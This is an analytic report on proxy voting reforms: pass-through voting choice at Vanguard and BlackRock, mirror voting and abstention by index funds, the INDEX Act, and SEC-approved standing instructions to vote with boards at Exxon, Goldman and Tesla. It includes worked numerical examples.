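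Weighting by assets also gives older and richer investors more say, as voting by shares always does. Segal reports that 39% of participants under 30 chose the ESG policy, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80, and that 25% of women did, compared with 15% of men. Participants under 30 barely affect the totals because they have less money invested.

People who save through a workplace plan may not choose the voting policy themselves. Nearly 80 retirement plan sponsors take part, and their plans have more than a million members. The nurse's employer, for example, could choose the policy for her retirement savings. Average assets per participant rose from about $110,000 to about $300,000 in a year, which suggests that larger accounts, perhaps including these plans, brought in much of the new money. Pass-through voting can therefore take a decision away from the asset manager without giving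 it to the saver, who bears the gain or loss.

### How far enrolment moves one fund's vote

The number of votes that change depends on how many investors enrol and on how many of them choose a policy that disagrees with the fund's:

votes changed = votable shares × share of assets enrolled × share of enrolled assets on policies that disagree

The nurse's fund has 3 million votes at the carmaker. This example assumes that its investors choose voting policies as Vanguard's did in 2026, leaving out the 1% on mirror voting. Two shareholder proposals are on the ballot. The first is for a climate report. Only the ESG policy supports it, while the fund, the board and Egan-Jones oppose it, so the votes for 12% of enrolled assets differ from the fund's. The second is for electing all the carmaker's directors every year. The fund and the ESG policy support it, while the board and Egan-Jones oppose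 it, so the votes for 60% of enrolled assets differ from the fund's (38% + 22%).

| Assets enrolled | Climate report: votes moved to "for" | Yearly elections: votes moved to "against" |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 14,400 | 72,000 |
| 25% | 90,000 | 450,000 |
| 100% | 360,000 | 1,800,000 |

At today's 4% enrolment, the programme changes 0.5% of the fund's votes on the first proposal and 2.4% on the second. If holders of 100 million shares vote at the carmaker, the larger shift lowers support by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With everyone enrolled, most of the fund's votes would go against its own policy, and support for yearly elections would fall by 1.8 points, enough to defeat a proposal that would otherwise have passed with 51%.

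The board-aligned policy is popular, but choosing it usually changes few votes. Vanguard's own votes differed from it on only 0.4% to 1.2% of items in data that Brav and colleagues collected for 2023 to 2025. But they differed on 10% to 29% of shareholders' governance proposals, which are among the proposals most likely to have close votes.

The ESG policy differed from Vanguard's votes on 25% to 29% of all items, partly because it opposes auditors who have served for 20 years or more. Egan-Jones's policy agreed with Vanguard on nearly every environmental and social proposal, since both routinely oppose them. But it disagreed on 17% to 33% of pay votes, so an investor who picks it to keep politics out of voting may also end up opposing more pay plans.

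### Past votes that would have changed

Brav and colleagues estimated what a much larger programme could do by recalculating close votes as if every investor in Vanguard's index funds had chosen a policy, in the same proportions as those who actually did. They found that the result would have changed in two close votes in 2024 and in 14 of 132 in 2025.

Both of the 2024 votes whose outcomes would have flipped under pass-through voting were at Tesla. Shareholder proposals to elect the whole board every year and to adopt a majority-vote standard passed with Vanguard's support. They would have failed under pass-through voting because many of the investors who selected a voting policy chose to follow the board. *The Proxy Voting Revolution*, an early account from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, quoted Brav as saying that voting choice might strengthen "the hand of corporate executives", but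 the version of the analysis it described tested only 15 votes.

In 2025, by contrast, some shareholder proposals that Vanguard and management had opposed would have passed, and some pay plans that both had supported would have failed. The votes against management must have come mainly from the two policies run by proxy advisers, since votes under the board-aligned policy would have followed management's recommendations. The two proxy adviser policies together accounted for 41% of enrolled assets that year.

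The results from the two years are consistent if voting choice weakens whichever side Vanguard is on, so that activists gain when Vanguard opposes them and lose when it supports them. Breaking up any large block of votes would have this effect, and this conclusion is more certain than the number of flipped results.

*Comments on The Proxy Voting Revolution* (Fox, 2026) sets out three assumptions behind the number: the programme covers all Vanguard funds, every investor chooses, and they choose in the same proportions as the early participants. Vanguard plans to meet the first for its US equity index funds in 2027. The second is far from current experience, since 96% of assets are not enrolled. The third is doubtful because the researchers themselves elsewhere describe the people who opt in as unrepresentative. The board-aligned policy's share also rose from 24% to 38% in the year after the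 data end, so repeating the calculation with the 2026 mix would probably produce fewer defeats for management.

### How well the menu fits

The case for pass-through voting is that investors disagree and one manager can't represent them all. A menu of voting policies helps only if it includes something close to what they want. Montagnes, Peskowitz and Sridharan (2025), in *How well do voting choice policies represent investor preferences?*, tested whether the first menus did this by surveying people on management and shareholder proposals. They used the answers to estimate where investors stand on several ideological dimensions, then compared those positions with those of the policies on the menus.

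The policies were clustered on two of the dimensions: the left–right scale and willingness to restrict managers' freedom for socially conservative reasons. Investors whose views fall outside the clusters have no policy close to their views, and adding more policies won't help them if the new ones are similar to the old ones.

Montagnes and colleagues found that adding one simple policy, which sides with the majority of survey respondents, could bring votes closer to investors' views. Suppose a menu has one policy that supports all ten of a season's disputed proposals and another that supports none. An investor who favours five of them will disagree with five votes whichever policy she picks. If most investors favour the same five, a majority policy would match her views on all ten. But survey respondents haven't read the companies' filings, so the policy would be no better informed than they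 are.

One of the two shareholders behind the Tesla proposals complains in CorpGov.net's *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution: Quick Thoughts* that none of the big managers offers a voting policy for people who own a slice of the whole economy and want companies to stop harming one another. The shareholder was worried to learn that the Tesla proposals would have lost, but still thinks that passing votes to investors is the right direction. The shareholder also suggests that each policy should state how often it has departed from management's recommendations, which would be more informative than a name like "Wealth-Focused".

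Even if a written voting policy matches an investor's views, it may not produce the votes she expects. Brav and colleagues examined 1,014 votes on directors in which the Glass Lewis ESG policy and the Glass Lewis benchmark conflicted. They could trace 664 of the ESG policy's votes to its written guidelines. The other 350, about a third, were all cast against directors, and the researchers couldn't attribute them to any published rule. Glass Lewis may have had good reasons for those votes, but an investor couldn't have known them when she enrolled.

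Advisers also have little financial reason to do better. Asset managers pay them a flat fee for each policy, regardless of how many investors choose it or how well the advisers apply it. Managers could instead pay according to take-up, but Brav and colleagues point out that advisers might then market their policies directly to investors, and that higher fees would leave managers with less to spend on their own stewardship.

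Brav and colleagues also discuss two alternatives to the menu of voting policies. Jill Fisch and Jeff Schwartz would have managers survey their investors, which could match votes more closely to investors' views but still depends on investors responding. Griffin would open the system to many more outside policies. Brav and colleagues think this could overwhelm investors and give votes to groups with unusual agendas.

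### Most votes follow the default

In Vanguard's research, 57% of investors said they wanted to take part in voting programmes, but only about 2% of those eligible have done so. Some may not know the programme exists. Others may reasonably have decided that three votes at a carmaker aren't worth ten minutes of reading, which economists call rational apathy. A menu of voting policies reduces the effort but doesn't give investors a much better reason to take part.

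The ESG U.S. Stock ETF shows how much the default matters. Its investors presumably care about ESG issues, and in the year to June 2025, the owners of 80% of the enrolled assets chose the ESG voting policy. But only about 5% of the fund's assets were enrolled, so Vanguard cast 96% of the fund's votes under its own policy and 4% under the ESG policy.

BlackRock describes leaving the vote with its stewardship team as "itself a choice". That is persuasive for a pension fund whose trustees compared the options, but less so for an investor who never opened the email offering them. Not enrolling doesn't mean that an investor objects to the manager's votes, since those who are happy with them have the least reason to enrol. Even among enrolled assets at Vanguard, 28% are on the fund's own policy. The true level of support for the default must be higher than that, but nobody knows how much higher.

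A fund has other options for the votes of investors who make no choice. It could divide them in the same proportions as the votes of investors who do choose, but at today's enrolment the owners of 4% of the assets would then decide the votes of the other 96%. It could also mirror the votes of other shareholders, which would give everyone outside the fund more influence. Brav and colleagues see advantages in leaving these votes with the manager, because a large block gives the manager a reason to do some research and investors who object can opt out.

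### When free choice leaves investors worse off

Apathy and poor menus are practical problems, and better software might reduce both. A more basic problem is that voting choice can be inefficient even when taking part costs nothing, as *Voting Choice* (Malenko and Malenko, 2025) shows with a model. A manager may know things about a proposal that its investors don't. Investors who take back their votes to express their preferences lose the benefit of that knowledge and reduce the benefit to everyone else.

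An example much simpler than their model shows how this can happen. Three investors hold all the votes at a company. A proposal is equally likely to make each of them $10 richer or $10 poorer, and only their fund manager knows which. Each investor is also equally likely to like or dislike the proposal for other reasons, and values getting their way at $11. Because $11 is more than $10, an investor who likes the proposal wants it to pass even if it loses money, and one who dislikes it wants it to fail even if it makes money. Each investor therefore does best to take back their vote from the manager, whatever the other two do.

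If all three leave their votes with the manager, the proposal passes only when it makes money. An investor who likes it then gains $21 half the time, or $10.50 on average. If all three vote for themselves, the proposal passes whenever at least two of them like it, and it is as likely to lose money as to make it. For an investor who likes it, the chance of passing is three in four and the average gain when it passes is $11, so the overall average gain is ¾ × $11 = $8.25.

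| Investor | Manager votes for all | All vote for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the proposal | +$10.50 | +$8.25 |
| Dislikes the proposal | −$0.50 | −$2.75 |

Both kinds of investor are worse off on average when everyone votes, even though each was right to take back the vote. Making it easier to enrol wouldn't help, because the voting itself causes the harm.

The argument depends on the manager knowing something useful. Bebchuk and Hirst found that the big managers spend little time on each company, so passing votes through may lose little knowledge on most routine items. The loss could matter more in a contested merger, which a manager is more likely to study. Investors who choose from a menu also rely on an adviser that may have done some of its own research. Large institutional clients sometimes know more than the manager, so taking back their votes could improve the result in those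 cases.

### Bargaining with boards

Asset managers influence companies in meetings as well as through votes, and a board listens partly because of how many votes the manager can cast. Vanguard states in its note on ExxonMobil that its stewardship teams do not represent the shares of investors who chose another policy. Those investors currently hold less than 3% of the eligible assets (72% of the 4% enrolled). BlackRock has given up more of its voting power, since clients with about 10% of its index equity assets now vote through Voting Choice.

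Some critics of the big managers would welcome pass-through voting because it leaves stewardship teams with fewer votes. Coates, for example, argued that it is a problem for a dozen people to have so much influence over American companies. Brav and colleagues worry about losing the current arrangement, in which companies and activists can put their case to a few large holders that have some reason to prepare. If a manager controls fewer votes, its research costs just as much but affects fewer of them. Nobody has clearly taken over the manager's role in negotiations either. A proxy adviser may control many votes at a company because investors chose its voting policy, but those investors never asked it to bargain for them.

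The board-aligned policy weakens the manager's position in a second way. If everyone enrolled and chose policies in the 2026 proportions, the stewardship team of the nurse's fund would control only 28% of its 3 million votes at the carmaker. Another 38%, or 1.14 million votes, would go to the carmaker's board whatever it did, so the board would have less reason to offer the team anything in return for its support.

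## Mirror voting and abstention by index funds

Investors have enrolled only about 4% of the eligible assets in Vanguard's pass-through programme, so Vanguard still decides most of its index funds' votes. Two other reforms would end managers' control of those votes even if investors made no choice. Under mirror voting, an index fund votes its shares in the same proportions as other shareholders. Under abstention, it votes neither for nor against any proposal. Supporters of both rules want index funds to stop deciding corporate elections, but the two rules can produce opposite results on the same proposal.

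### The arithmetic

Let *f* be the fraction of other shareholders' votes that are in favour. An index fund with *q* shares then casts:

votes for = *q* × *f*

votes against = *q* × (1 − *f*)

Suppose the carmaker has 100 shares outstanding and index funds hold 25 of them. The holders of the other 75 shares cast 44 votes for a proposal and 21 against it, and don't vote the remaining 10. So *f* is 44 ÷ 65, or 67.7%, and the index funds cast 16.9 votes for and 8.1 against. The total is 60.9 for and 29.1 against.

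The funds could instead decline to vote for or against, either by returning no ballot, which leaves their shares out of the quorum, or by formally voting "abstain", which counts their shares toward it.

| What the index funds do | Shares present | Support, votes cast | Support, shares present | Support, shares outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 90 | 67.7%, passes | 67.7%, passes | 60.9%, passes |
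| Return no ballot | 65 | 67.7%, passes | 67.7%, passes | 44.0%, fails |
| Vote "abstain" | 90 | 67.7%, passes | 48.9%, fails | 44.0%, fails |

When only votes cast are counted, all three give the same percentage, because adding votes in the existing proportions doesn't change those proportions. The choice matters for mergers and many charter amendments, which need approval from a set share of all outstanding stock, and at companies that count abstentions.

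When index funds stay out of a merger vote, the merger becomes harder to approve. It still needs more than 50 votes, but these must now come from 75 shares, so the requirement rises from half of the available shares to two thirds. Mirroring makes approval easier, because every vote from another shareholder brings some index votes with it. If other shareholders cast *v* votes in total, each of their votes counts as

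1 + *q* ÷ *v*

votes. In the example that is 1 + 25 ÷ 65, or about 1.38. The fewer people vote, the more each vote counts.

### Lund's case for abstention and Macey's for mirroring

Dorothy Lund argued for abstention in a 2018 law-review article, *The Case Against Passive Shareholder Voting*. As Hu and colleagues summarise her argument, index fund managers have weak incentives, so their votes add noise or repeat a proxy adviser's opinion. If they stopped voting, power would return to investors who chose to own the company and pay for their own research.

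Lund noted that removing 20% to 25% of the votes changes how much support a proposal needs and might let a small minority win a contested election. She therefore proposed letting a passive fund keep its votes if it promised always to mirror other shareholders' votes.

In *Mirror Voting Can Prevent Index Funds From Undermining U.S. Stock Markets*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Yale law professor Jonathan Macey argues that index funds should generally vote in the same proportions as other shareholders. If 75% of the other shareholders' votes favour a proposal, 75% of the fund's votes should too. Index funds hold 23% of the US stock market by value, and Macey argues that they neither know nor care how individual companies perform. He also argues that because they promise to invest passively, they should vote passively. Fund investors who want to vote for themselves could still do so.

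Macey accuses index funds of rubber-stamping management, and also blames them for the board changes at ExxonMobil after a campaign by the activist fund Engine No. 1. Both could be true of different votes. But funds that helped remove directors weren't rubber-stamping management, and mirror voting would take away that check on boards unless the other shareholders also wanted change.

Both arguments depend on who the other shareholders are. They include hedge funds and stock pickers who have studied the company, but also individuals, executives who own their employer's stock, and funds that automatically follow ISS. Mirroring increases the weight of all their votes by the same proportion. If the carmaker's founder casts 20 of the 65 votes in the example, the founder controls 22% of the votes when index funds decide for themselves (20 of 90). That share rises to 31% (20 of 65) if the funds abstain,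 and in effect to the same level if they mirror.

Lund and Macey make a good case that index funds know little about most companies. But fund managers can still write sensible general rules for voting, so this lack of knowledge doesn't show that their votes do harm. Neither mirror voting nor abstention would let funds apply such rules.

### A recount of twenty years of votes

Hu and colleagues recounted 644,954 ballot items from 9,451 US companies between 2005 and 2025 to find out how often these rules would have changed the result. They estimated how many votes index funds held at each meeting and reassigned those votes under several rules. The table gives the figures from the June 2026 version of their paper.

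| Rule for index funds | Flips | Share of items | Flips that went against management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror other shareholders | 12 | 0.002% | 17% |
| Vote "abstain" | 1,996 | 0.31% | 91% |
| Follow management | 1,439 | 0.22% | 0% |
| Follow ISS | 2,890 | 0.51% | 96% |
| Follow Glass Lewis | 2,346 | 0.46% | 89% |

The percentages for ISS and Glass Lewis cover fewer items because the recount had to use estimates of their recommendations. Abstention flipped about 166 times as many vote outcomes as mirroring, and Hu and colleagues conclude that mirroring would have been the least disruptive of the rules they tested.

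However, the figure of 12 mostly results from the method. The recount assumes that index funds' votes split in the same way as the whole meeting's, rather than using their actual votes, and then replaces them with the split among everyone else. Under that assumption the two splits are the same, so mirroring can hardly change anything.

An example in the paper shows what this misses. Shareholders cast 10 million votes on a director, 5.5 million for and 4.5 million against. Index funds cast 3 million of these, 2.7 million of them in favour, while the other shareholders voted 2.8 million for and 4.2 million against. Under mirroring, the director's support would fall from 55% to 40%, and the director would lose. But because the recount uses only the totals, it would assign the index funds 1.65 million votes for and 1.35 million against, leave the other shareholders with the same 55 to 45 split,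 and record no flip.

Real index funds don't vote like the average shareholder. In Brav and colleagues' data, Vanguard departed from boards' recommendations on about 1% of items, while about 8% of votes went against the average director in Broadridge's 2025 count. If other index funds vote like Vanguard, mirroring would have reduced support for management more often than the recount suggests. Researchers could repeat the recount with the actual votes that funds report on Form N-PX.

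The 12 flips come from abstentions. Suppose 100 shares are present at a meeting, with 49.5 for, 44.5 against and 6 abstaining, and the company includes abstentions in the total. The proposal fails with 49.5%. If index funds hold 25 of the shares, they are assigned a quarter of the abstentions in the recount, or 1.5. Mirroring turns these into about 0.8 votes for and 0.7 against, and the proposal passes with 50.3%. This adjustment can only raise support, and all 12 flips were proposals that had failed and would have passed. Ten were management proposals, mainly on pay and company charters, and two were shareholder proposals, at McKesson in 2009 and Macy's in 2019. When Hu and colleagues removed the effect of abstentions in a further test, they found no flips.

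They interpret the 12 flips as cases where informed shareholders disagreed with index funds, but their method can't show this because it never separates the two groups' votes. They also write that all 12 were on items where a proxy adviser disagreed with management, but their own breakdown puts four of the 12 among items where management and the advisers agreed.

The same problem affects Hu and colleagues' reply to the common objection that mirroring would pass on the influence of proxy advisers. They argue that if it did, mirroring would have caused thousands of flips, as following ISS would have. But the recount didn't measure how closely the other shareholders followed ISS. A mirroring fund would copy whatever influence ISS has over them. If a negative recommendation lowers other shareholders' support for a pay plan by 25 points, it lowers support among the mirrored votes by 25 points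 too.

The assumption matters less for the other rules, which would move the whole block of index votes to one side or out of the count. Under formal abstention, almost all of the 1,772 flips on management proposals other than director elections went against management, while almost all of the 175 flips on shareholder proposals went in its favour. In both cases, proposals that had passed would have failed. Formal abstention therefore works against change, whoever proposes it. The effect was strongest for proposals that needed a supermajority, where about 11% of management proposals other than director elections would have had a different result.

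### Why the estimates keep changing

Before the June paper, Partnoy and Bishop (2025) sent the SEC a white paper, *Empirical Study of "Mirror Voting"*, which found that mirroring by index funds would have changed 198 of 337,807 outcomes. An undated abstract on ECGI's website, which appears to describe the later version of 17 September 2026, puts the effect at "fewer than half a percent of outcomes", and possibly much less, depending on the method.

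| Version | Outcomes changed by mirroring | Would miss quorum if index funds stayed away |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 0.06% | not compared here |
| June 2026 | 0.002% | about 10% |
| September 2026 | under 0.5% | about 3% |

Half a percent of the June sample would be more than 3,000 outcomes. That is a ceiling and not an estimate, but it leaves far more room for disruption than the number 12 did. The December paper also has a result that is hard to believe. It reports that 142,982 of 342,537 director elections would have turned out differently if all institutions had voted with the majority, although nearly all directors win easily and voting with the majority should rarely change who wins. (Partnoy also discloses advising and investing in a company that sells software for voting by personal preference.)

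The fall in the quorum estimate matters for policy. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, from December 2026, cites the September figure of about 3% and states that managers may agree with index funds not to vote. In June, Hu and colleagues had warned that one meeting in ten would have missed its quorum.

The new abstract mentions "a refined vote-counting methodology" but doesn't link it to the quorum figure. The June results suggest two other possible reasons for the change. One is the quorum that each company requires. The failure rate was 10.93% if every company needed a majority of its shares to be present, but only 3.77% if every company needed one third. The researchers got 10.13% by using each company's own rule where they could find it and assuming a majority elsewhere. It is odd that this is so close to the majority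 figure, because they also write that most public companies have adopted the one-third minimum. If so, the true rate should be nearer to 4%.

The other possible reason is that the two figures count different things. The June figure of 10.13% is a share of ballot items, though it is reported in the abstract as one in ten meetings. The SEC's figure is a share of meetings. The two shares can differ if the meetings that miss quorum have more or fewer items than usual.

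A typical company would still have a quorum if its index funds' shares were not counted as present. Attendance averaged 84% of shares in 2026, and index funds held an average of 22% in the June data, so about 62% would remain. Companies where few other shareholders vote could fall short of a quorum.

The June paper presents missed quorums and the 1,996 flips as two drawbacks of abstention. But the flips are based on index funds attending and voting "abstain", while the missed quorums are based on them staying away. A fund can't do both at the same meeting, so the drawbacks shouldn't be added together. The SEC's guidance notes that a fund could agree to vote only "abstain", which would help companies reach their quorum.

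### Neutral compared with what

Hu and colleagues call a rule neutral if it changes few past results and doesn't favour one side. In *Mirroring the Market*, Atkinson and Macey instead use a standard they call outcome neutrality, which means that index funds' votes should not change the result that would have followed if only the other investors had voted. Simple mirroring can fail this standard, even though Macey supports mirroring in general.

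Their main example is an extreme case in which an index fund holds half of a company's 100 shares. Only one of the other 50 shares is voted, in favour of a resolution. The fund mirrors this 100% support by casting all 50 of its votes in favour, so the meeting reaches its quorum with 51 shares and the resolution passes. Without the fund's votes, the meeting would not have been valid.

The problem also arises at ordinary levels of turnout. The next table applies the merger standard to the carmaker, where index funds hold 25 shares and others 75. The neutral result depends on whether more than half of the 75 shares support the deal.

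| Votes of the other 75 shares | Support among the 75 | Neutral result | Index funds mirror | Index funds stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 for, 21 against, 10 absent | 58.7% | Passes | 60.9%, passes | 44.0%, fails |
| 36 for, 20 against, 19 absent | 48.0% | Fails | 52.1%, passes | 36.0%, fails |

Mirroring gives the wrong result in the second row because it ignores the 19 absent shares, which are supposed to count against a merger. Staying out gives the wrong result in the first row because it adds 25 more absent shares. The errors go in opposite directions, so neither rule is neutral for mergers.

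Atkinson and Macey propose "context-dependent mirroring", in which the fund adjusts its votes to the applicable voting standard and copies other shareholders' unvoted shares as well as their votes for and against. In the second row, the fund would cast 12 votes for and 6.7 against and leave 6.3 shares unvoted. Total support would be 48 out of 100 shares, the same percentage as among the other shareholders. If a meeting would miss its quorum without the fund's shares, the fund might have to withhold all of them, because voting them on any item makes them present for the whole meeting.

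This would be difficult in practice. The fund needs to know how many shares others have left unvoted. That number isn't certain until voting closes, and the fund must send its own instructions before then. It would also have to stop voting on everything, a custom that Atkinson and Macey say a manager's legal duties don't require.

It is less clear how often the correction would matter. According to Hu and colleagues, Atkinson and Macey accept that simple mirroring would have changed only a small fraction of past results. Hu and colleagues compare mirroring with the actual votes, in which index funds voted as they pleased, but Atkinson and Macey think the right comparison is with a meeting that index funds didn't attend. Under both comparisons, a vote is perfectly neutral when the preferences of the nurse and the funds' other investors have no effect on it, even though these investors own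 a quarter of the company in economic terms.

### How other shareholders might adapt

Recounts of past votes assume that everyone else would have voted the same way, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their recount does too. But people choose their votes partly by guessing how others will vote, and a new rule for a quarter of the shares would change those guesses.

Recounting past votes as if index funds had mirrored other shareholders can be misleading, because some shareholders might vote differently under mirroring. Suppose other shareholders cast 30 votes for one of a carmaker's directors and 35 against, and the index funds cast 23 for and 2 against. The director wins with 59%. If the index funds had split their votes in the same proportion as the other shareholders, the director would have received 46%, short of a majority. But some of the 35 votes against may have come from investors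 who wanted only to embarrass the board and knew that the index funds would keep the director in office. Under mirroring, those investors might vote in favour, and the director might win.

More results could also change as investors, activists and boards adapt. Investors who used to ignore a proposal because index funds would settle it might begin to vote. Activists and boards would stop lobbying index fund managers and focus on the remaining voters, whose votes would each carry more weight. Boards might withdraw proposals that they could have passed before, and shareholders might submit different ones. None of this appears in the historical record, because no market has had such a rule for all its index funds.

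Lund and Talley (2026), in *House of Mirrors*, use game theory to study these responses. They conclude that mirroring is "far from a neutral policy reform". In their models, it distorts both the group's decision and the incentive to gather information about a vote. The effect on information is hard to predict because an investor whose vote counts 1.38 times has more reason to study the proposal, but also more reason to use the extra weight for private ends, such as backing a merger that benefits another company the investor owns. Lund, who once offered mirroring as an acceptable alternative to abstention, now advises lawmakers to "tread carefully" before requiring it at scale.

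Models of this kind show that a distortion is possible but don't measure its size. Researchers could measure it in a trial where some large funds adopted mirroring and others didn't. They would compare turnout and voting at companies where the mirroring funds owned a lot of stock with those where they owned little.

Lund and Talley also complain that people use "mirror voting" to mean very different things. Under Hu and colleagues' main rule, funds copy the votes of shareholders other than index funds. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the White House was considering a rule under which managers would copy the votes of their own clients who chose to vote. In a third version, a fund casts all its votes with the majority of other shareholders, so if they split 51 to 49, the fund votes 100 to 0. In the June recount, that version caused 132 flips instead of 12, even with the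 assumption that favours mirroring.

### What the INDEX Act would require

Descriptions of the main bill in the U.S. Congress, the *INDEX Act* (2025), differ on which of these rules it contains. Hu and colleagues write that funds would have to mirror the market for all investors who give no voting instructions. Their June paper quotes a clause requiring votes "in proportion to the instructions received from other shareholders of the issuer", but that clause isn't in the bill that Senator Dan Sullivan and eight colleagues introduced on 8 May 2025. The law firm White & Case's summary is closer to the text. It says that managers could not vote shares without instructions, though the bill has exceptions.

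It applies when a manager, together with its affiliates, controls more than 1% of the votes at a company. The manager must then vote the shares held by its index funds as the funds' investors instruct, in proportion to their holdings. How it treats investors who give no instructions depends on the matter being voted on.

| Matter | What the manager may do with shares that have no instructions |
|---|---|
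| Routine | Vote them as it chooses |
| Not routine, including all director elections | Leave them unvoted |
| Needs a majority of all outstanding shares | Mirror the votes of all other shareholders, or leave them unvoted |

The basic rule is pass-through voting, and shares without investor instructions go unvoted by default. Mirror voting is optional and allowed only on matters such as mergers, where unvoted shares would otherwise count against the proposal. The exception refers to "a majority of the outstanding securities", so it is unclear whether it covers charter changes that need two thirds or more. If it doesn't, unvoted index fund shares would make those changes much harder to pass.

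The manager would also have a strong reason not to ask for instructions. Under the "INvestor Democracy is EXpected" bill, a manager that asks any investors must ask all of them, send them the company's voting documents unless they decline, and give them at least five business days to reply. It can't charge the company for any of this. But the bill also lets a manager choose not to ask about non-routine matters, and protects it from liability for the votes it then doesn't cast. For a fund with thousands of companies and millions of investors, not asking would be far cheaper. The bill could therefore lead index funds to stop voting on directors entirely, without increasing voting by their investors.

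Missed quorums would be less of a problem than if the manager stayed away entirely. The manager could still vote on routine matters, such as approving the company's auditor, and one such vote would make its shares count as present for the whole meeting. The bill doesn't settle whether those shares would then count as abstentions on the other items.

A House bill, the *Empowering Shareholders Act of 2026*, would give managers more choice. On non-routine matters, an index fund could follow its investors' instructions, abstain while trying to count towards the quorum, have the vote counters use its shares to mirror other shareholders' votes under SEC rules, or follow the board's recommendation. Leaving the mirroring to the vote counters would solve the timing problem, since they know how everyone else has voted. Managers would keep their discretion on routine matters, which in this bill include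 ordinary director elections and executive pay, but lose it on shareholder proposals and on management proposals that someone campaigns against, which are among the votes most likely to be close.

The House bill protects a manager from liability whichever of the four options it picks. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* that the SEC's new guidance already accepts mirroring for passive clients, so the bill's most distinctive addition may be the protection for following the board. Following the board would be the simplest choice for a manager that also wants to run companies' pension plans, but it would not be neutral. In the June recount, following management produced 1,439 flips, all in management's favour.

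## Standing instructions to vote with the board

Companies can already collect automatic votes for their boards without a new law. Since September 2025, SEC staff have cleared plans by Exxon Mobil, Goldman Sachs and Tesla to ask individual shareholders for a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends. Shareholders give the instruction once, and it applies at later meetings until they change it. The plans are for people who own a company's shares themselves, not through a fund.

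### From an invitation to a vote

Suppose the nurse also owns 40 of the carmaker's shares through a broker, and the carmaker copies the Tesla programme described in *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board* (Lambert, 2026). When she enrols, she can have her shares voted with the board on every matter, or on every matter except contested director elections and any merger, acquisition or divestiture that needs a shareholder vote. The programme doesn't let her set a standing instruction to vote against the board or to follow anyone else's policy.

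If she does nothing, her 40 votes go to the board's side at every meeting. They are cast as soon as the carmaker files its final proxy statement with the SEC, before she has received the document. She can still override the instruction on any proposal or leave the programme, both for free, and she gets a reminder at least once a year.

SEC Rule 14a-4(d) normally limits a proxy to one meeting, and for annual meetings it has to be the next one. But a shareholder who enrols in a standing-instruction programme in 2026 may be authorising a vote in 2030 on a pay plan that nobody has written yet.

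SEC staff dealt with the problem through a no-action letter, in which they tell a company that they won't recommend enforcement if it does what it has described. Such a letter doesn't change the rule or stop shareholders from suing. According to the law firm Skadden, the SEC had already asked for comments on standing voting instructions in 2010, when people often called the idea "client directed voting".

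### The three staff letters

| Company | Date of letter | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Exxon Mobil | 15 September 2025 | First company allowed to run standing instructions itself |
| Goldman Sachs | 28 September 2026 | Relief from three more rules, and protections for employees |
| Tesla | 29 September 2026 | Enrolment at any time, and relief for any company that copies the design |

Arnold & Porter's *SEC Confirms No Enforcement Recommendation for the Exxon Mobil Retail Voting Program* (2025) lists the features of the program that SEC staff relied on. Only retail investors could join, and they had to opt in. They could opt out or override their standing instructions, and Exxon would send them yearly reminders. Exxon also offered the same two scopes of instruction that Tesla later used, according to GableGotwals' *Exxon Retail Shareholder Voting Program* (2025).

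Goldman had a recent reason to want more votes. In 2025, about a third of the votes cast opposed $80 million in retention bonuses for its two top executives, and holders of about a quarter of the shares didn't vote (Hunter 2026, *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*). Individuals own roughly 30% of the bank. Goldman also plans to invite current employees and former partners, who together hold more than 7.6%, to take part.

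Employees are in an awkward position because the executives whose pay is on the ballot also run the firm that promotes them. The SEC staff's *The Goldman Sachs Group, Inc* (2026) notes Goldman's promises that it will not suggest enrolment is a condition of employment or partnership, that enrolment will not affect pay or advancement, and that it will take reasonable steps to prevent misuse of employees' enrolment status. Goldman itself enforces these promises, which matter because an employee who leaves the programme just before a pay vote might worry about who can see that.

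The three extra rules in Goldman's letter deal mainly with asking shareholders for votes before they have the proxy statement. Goldman promised that participants would still receive the statement no later than the proxy card or voting form for each meeting.

Tesla's request and the staff's approval are dated the same day and followed what Tesla called "months-long" discussions. According to Hunter, an SEC official wrote that the relief applies to any issuer that runs its programme the same way. Tesla also envisages broker-run "hubs" where an investor could enrol in several companies' programmes at once. A hub would make joining much easier, but would also let an investor hand votes to a dozen boards without looking at any of the companies.

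### One instruction or a menu

The staff issued further guidance on 8 October 2026. According to Hunter's summary, companies don't have to run a programme, and those with one don't have to offer any alternative to the board's recommendations, such as a standing instruction to vote against them. With some caveats, they may let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations instead.

Jill Fisch had proposed something broader in a 2017 law-review article, *Standing Voting Instructions*. As Hu and colleagues describe it, an investor would commit in advance to a policy, such as voting the same way as a designated investor. The nurse might choose to copy a public pension fund that she trusts. Hu and colleagues call Exxon's programme a "single-option version" of this idea. Institutions with custom policies have been able to choose their own standing instructions for years.

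After the October guidance, a company may offer more than one option but has little reason to, because it would be spending money to recruit votes against its own board. Brokers are more likely to offer several options. EconoTimes' *As You Sow Presses Robinhood To Expand Proxy Voting Choices* (2026) reports that As You Sow, a shareholder group, has asked the broker Robinhood to give its customers more options. Robinhood's chief executive had welcomed Tesla's programme and said the broker helped make it happen.

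### What enrolment does to a pay vote

Suppose the carmaker has 100 shares. Institutions hold 70 and vote 77% of them, which gives 53.9 votes. Individuals hold 30 and vote 30% of them, which gives 9. Of the 62.9 votes cast, a third, or about 21, oppose the executive pay plan. Individuals leave another 21 shares unvoted.

If a third of those silent shares enrol, the board gains 7 votes and nobody else changes their mind:

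opposition = 20.97 ÷ (62.9 + 7) = 30.0%

The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of enrolment. The 4% row uses the enrolment rate, by assets, in Vanguard's pass-through programme. The last column gives the level of opposition among the original 62.9 votes that would be just high enough to deny the plan a majority.

| Silent individual shares enrolled | Total votes | Opposition to the plan | Original opposition needed to stop a plan |
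|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 4% | 63.7 | 32.9% | 50.7% |
| One third | 69.9 | 30.0% | 55.6% |
| All | 83.9 | 25.0% | 66.7% |

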